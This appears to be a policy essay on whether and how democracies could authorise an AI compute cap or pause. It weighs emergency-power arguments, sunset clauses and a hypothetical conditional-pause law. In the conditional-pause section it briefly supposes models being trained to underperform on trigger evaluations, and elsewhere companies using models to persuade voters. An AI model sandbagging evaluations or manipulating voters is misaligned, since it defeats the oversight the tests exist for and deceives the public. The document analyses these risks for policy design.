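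Democratic procedures have usually taken longer than the forecast allows:

| What people were trying to get | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on the slave trade | Campaigners found a committee, 1787 | Parliament passes the ban, 1807 | 20 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nixon renounces the weapons, November 1969 | Treaty takes effect, March 1975 | More than 5 years |
| Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops | Campaigners start collecting signatures, early 2003 | National vote, November 2005 | Nearly 3 years |
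| Local vote on a data centre site in Wilmington, Ohio | City rezones the land, February 2026 | Voters overturn the decision, November 2026 | 9 months |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | Final talks open in Moscow, July 1963 | Treaty takes effect, October 1963 | 3 months |

The three governments agreed on the test ban quickly because they had been negotiating about tests for years and already knew most of what each would accept. Congressional elections, by contrast, follow a fixed schedule, and the next regular ones are in November 2028. If the forecast is right, the superhuman researcher will exist before voters have a chance to choose a Congress on this issue.

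Movements also grow too slowly. If PauseAI's London marches kept doubling at their recent rate, about 2,600 people would attend one at the end of 2027. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* made the same calculation for February 2029, a date based on older forecasts, and got about 10,000. The group's director cautioned against treating the doubling time as precise. He estimated about a 20% chance of having 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world with his present staff, and about 50% with ten employees.

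### How governments could lose the ability to act

The forecast matters for a compute cap because a cap works by controlling training. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that eventually wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. He assumes a regime like the institute's draft treaty and looks for developments that would break it.

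The most serious is the creation of a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can then run it. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it can only automate AI research, since it could design a more dangerous successor without another large training run. On this view, the superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would already be what a cap was supposed to prevent.

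Better methods also weaken a cap. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model today needs 10^25 operations, which is the Sanders–Casar threshold. At the slow rate, a developer could match it in two years with about 10^24 operations. At the fast rate, it would take about 3 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. Chips are spreading too, through smuggling and ordinary sales.

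The time to win a mandate can also run out for political reasons. People may come to depend on AI at work, in the armed forces and for companionship, so that a halt seems a greater sacrifice each year. Da Rui and Fournes similarly argue that governments find it harder to restrict a company once its systems are part of public infrastructure. AI companies may also use their own models to persuade voters. Barnett considers dependence difficult to reverse and company influence reversible, but thinks it is almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model.

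This complicates the advice to wait for a mandate, because AI may have already changed the public by the time it decides. Stockholm's drivers came to support the congestion charge once they were used to it, and people might come to accept unrestricted AI in the same way. American polls show little sign of that so far, though, and Barnett notes that job losses or misuse could push opinion the other way.

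He argues that nobody can see the points of no return in advance, so governments should act early. But the steps he recommends fall well short of a halt. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, fund ways of checking what a chip is doing, and make companies report their models' abilities. The United States and China would start exchanging information. These measures compel much less than a cap would, so they need much less public authorisation, and ordinary legislation would do. They also make later coercion easier, so someone who distrusts governments could fairly object that a system built to keep the choice open makes coercion more likely.

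### Mittiga's argument that safety comes first

The fullest argument for acting without public approval comes from the climate debate. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has *foundational* legitimacy if it can keep its people safe, now and in the future. It has *contingent* legitimacy if it uses its power in ways its people can accept. Today that usually means democracy and individual rights, but in the past it could depend on a ruler's religion or ancestry.

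Normally a government can satisfy both. In an emergency they may conflict, for instance if a majority votes against measures it needs to survive. Ross Mittiga, a political theorist, thinks safety should then take priority, because nobody can enjoy rights or self-government without it. Governments already put safety first in wars, and during the Covid-19 pandemic democracies postponed elections and restricted movement. His examples of such conflicts include carbon taxes defeated by voters in Washington State and by protesters in France. He suggests that governments might justifiably create bodies with the power to overturn such decisions.

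In his view, a government may use authoritarian measures only if nothing else would work in time and they have a reasonable chance of success, and it may go no further than the danger requires. He also mentions regular renewal, as the Roman Senate required of dictators. He calls the article a warning to act before an emergency leaves only authoritarian measures. *Democracy and Climate Action*, a close reading of the article, finds that its conclusion is best understood as conditional, so anyone who rejects a premise can reject it.

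Applied to AI, Mittiga's argument implies that a government could legitimately impose a compute cap that most voters opposed, and that a government that failed to prevent extinction would be illegitimate however democratic it was. The threat of extinction makes the case for putting safety first stronger than it is for most climate policies. But the factual premise is weaker, because climate scientists broadly agree about the danger while AI researchers disagree about whether there is one. Mittiga doesn't explain how probable a threat must be to justify overriding a vote. He also leaves open whether people have a duty to obey a legitimate government, so even if he is right, the cap could be legitimate in his sense without anyone being obliged to comply with it.

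### Who declares the emergency, and who ends it?

The main published reply is *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), by the political scientists Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace. They point out that anyone can call something a crisis, but an emergency is a legal status that only the proper authority can create. That authority must find that ordinary law cannot deal with the danger and that special powers probably can.

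Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, asks who the proper authorities are when the industries causing the harm have captured the state. The question is as awkward for AI campaigners. In the United States the authority would be the president, and in January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly to supply energy for new technology. Campaigners who ask for emergency powers over AI are therefore asking to give them to someone who may use them to speed up its development.

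Lazar and Wallace also doubt that climate change passes the test of necessity, since it is neither sudden nor temporary: "There is time to make laws." Mittiga answers with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth late this century unless governments start work now. He says this would surely be an emergency, although a slow one. If the forecast for 2027 is right, AI is closer to a sudden emergency than climate change is, which somewhat weakens this part of Lazar and Wallace's reply.

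Their next point still holds, however. They think people who want to bypass democracy believe that it *will not* act, not that it *cannot*. Congress can move quickly. In March 2020 it passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president's emergency declaration. It could pass the Sanders–Casar bill as fast, but it hasn't because most members don't want to. A short deadline is a reason to hurry a legislature, but it isn't by itself a reason to overrule one.

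It is also uncertain whether the measures would work. Lazar and Wallace say one country can't claim that emergency rule is necessary if success depends on others doing the same. A halt in the United States would face this problem if it only gave rivals time to catch up. They add that rulers who silence critics lose information. Chinese officials, for example, have switched off air monitors when pollution rose. An inspection system for AI would depend on staff who felt free to report bad news. Mittiga says there is no good evidence on whether democracies or dictatorships handle climate change better.

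The danger that officials will keep emergency powers is easier to document. Weimar Germany's leaders used emergency decrees so often that the method seemed normal by the time Hitler used it. *'Authoritarianism' May Be Necessary to Fight Climate Change, Cambridge Study Argues* (2022), published by the libertarian group FEE, cites economist Robert Higgs's "ratchet effect", in which governments give back only part of the power they take in a crisis. Mittiga accepts that the United States has been in a continuous state of emergency over terrorism since 2001.

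In his 2025 reply he puts his hope in mass protest and in citizens' assemblies with legal power to make climate policy. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* had already argued that Western states failed on climate because they weren't democratic enough. Both suggestions restore the public's role, but there may not be time for either.

### Powers that lapse, and votes that come later

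Lazar and Wallace describe emergency government in a democracy as a change in the usual order: "Act first, then deliberate to ratify and review." Several designs try to make sure the deliberation happens.

The simplest is a power that lapses unless someone renews it, and it matters a lot who that is. Under the American National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since, and Congress normally needs two thirds of both houses to stop them. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. MPs always voted to keep it, but most of its temporary powers had expired by March 2022, when the main two-year limit ran out.

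A compute cap that lapsed after a year would give opponents a real chance to end it, perhaps too good a chance. In the Senate, 41 members can usually block a bill, so a minority could end the cap by preventing a vote to renew it. Congress could guarantee a vote in which 51 senators would be enough to renew the cap. Supporters would then have to win a majority again each time, and foreign governments would hesitate to sign a treaty with a country whose limits might expire within a year.

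Another design puts the question to the public after a trial, as Stockholm did with its congestion charge. The US has no national referendum, so the nearest equivalent would be a halt that expired soon after the 2028 elections unless the new Congress renewed it. This works only if the government can undo what it does in the meantime. A stopped training run can be restarted, but destroying chips or banning researchers from their field for years would prejudge the vote. Consent given in 2029 can also show only that people are willing to live with what the government did in 2027, and can't authorise it after the fact.

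A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defended broader emergency powers, but only in established democracies and with expiry dates, open procedures and courts that actively review each measure. These safeguards limit abuse, but they do not require governments to ask the public for anything.

### A conditional pause, from statute to renewal

Under a *conditional pause*, legislators approve a halt in advance, to begin only if a model reaches specified test results. Hubinger's preferred policies work this way. People who doubt that AI is dangerous can support the law because they give up little unless the tests prove them wrong, and voters can debate it before a frightening accident happens.

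Suppose Congress adopted such a law next year. The dates and numbers here are invented.

| Date | What happens | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | Committees hold public hearings on how much risk to accept | Nobody yet, but the public can object |
| June 2027 | Congress passes a law: if a model completes 80% of a fixed set of AI research tasks, all training above 10^25 operations stops for six months | Congress and the president |
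| October 2027 | Government evaluators find that a model has passed, and the halt begins within two weeks | Nobody new: the evaluators apply the law |
| December 2027 | A court hears the companies' claim that the evaluators ran the test badly | Nobody new: the judges check that the evaluators followed the law |
| April 2028 | Congress extends the halt for six months | Congress, in a recorded vote |
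| October 2028 | Congress extends it once more, to April 2029 | Congress, in a recorded vote |
| November 2028 | Voters elect a new House and a third of the Senate, knowing how members voted | The public |
| By April 2029 | The new Congress renews the halt or lets it end | Congress, with fresh authority |

This halt would do well on the four-part test for early action. But the public votes only once, more than a year after the halt begins, and then it chooses between candidates who also disagree about many other things. Congress's June 2027 vote gives the halt legal authority but not a public mandate, since few of its members won their seats by promising a halt. A country that holds referendums could do better by putting the statute to voters before anyone knows whether its trigger will be met.

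The trigger is the hardest part to write. Choosing 80% of the tasks rather than 50% is a choice about risk, so Congress should make it and explain it. The law would also have to name the method of measurement. If it had set the trigger at progress 1.5 times faster than the historical rate, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would have started a halt, but some of its alternative calculations would not. One of METR's main conclusions is that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, but METR removed the evidence for this from the public version of its report. If a halt rested on secret evidence, the public couldn't check whether the condition it had accepted had been met.

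Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests, or stop just short of the threshold and carry on with smaller runs. Barnett's argument raises a deeper problem. By the time a model passes a test of research ability, it already exists and somebody may have copied it, so a halt would prevent the next model but not remove this one. The law would need an earlier trigger, such as a rise in the share of a company's research that AI does. Anthropic has published a graph of this share, which Lifland and colleagues used, so companies can measure it, although an outside body would have to check their figures. An earlier trigger gives more protection but makes a false alarm more likely, and the people who approved the halt would feel misled if it stopped AI that turned out to be harmless.

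### Why urgency doesn't excuse waiting to mobilise

PauseAI argues for building a movement even when time is short, rather than leaving the work to lobbyists for emergency powers and conditional laws. Da Rui and Fournes count readiness for a sudden event among their conditions for a pause, and argue that this readiness "has to exist before the window opens". They borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from Mark and Paul Engler, who use it for a brief surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual supporters. A disaster might bring millions of people into the streets within days, but only an organisation that already existed could tell them what to ask for.

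After a serious AI accident, PauseAI UK plans for its volunteers to urge every major newspaper to mention a global pause, and for protesters to stand outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opens negotiations. The reader who worked out the growth of the marches put the chance of this whole sequence at about 0.5%, based on a 50% chance that the movement keeps growing, a 10% chance of a suitable accident, and a 10% chance that the government responds. The director raised the chance of an accident to about 30% and objected to treating the accident and the response as independent, because a government is much more likely to respond after an accident. Neither had data for these numbers, but the objection is sound. Using the director's 30%, the total would be 7.5% if the government had a 50% chance of responding after an accident.

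*Explaining the joke* argues that the public's reaction to a warning shot depends on which policies and explanations people have prepared beforehand. Frightened people will support some kind of response, and in the United States the president could act fastest. If campaigners had already persuaded Congress to pass a conditional pause, public pressure could go into enforcing a law that legislators had debated calmly; otherwise it might go into a presidential order that nobody had debated.
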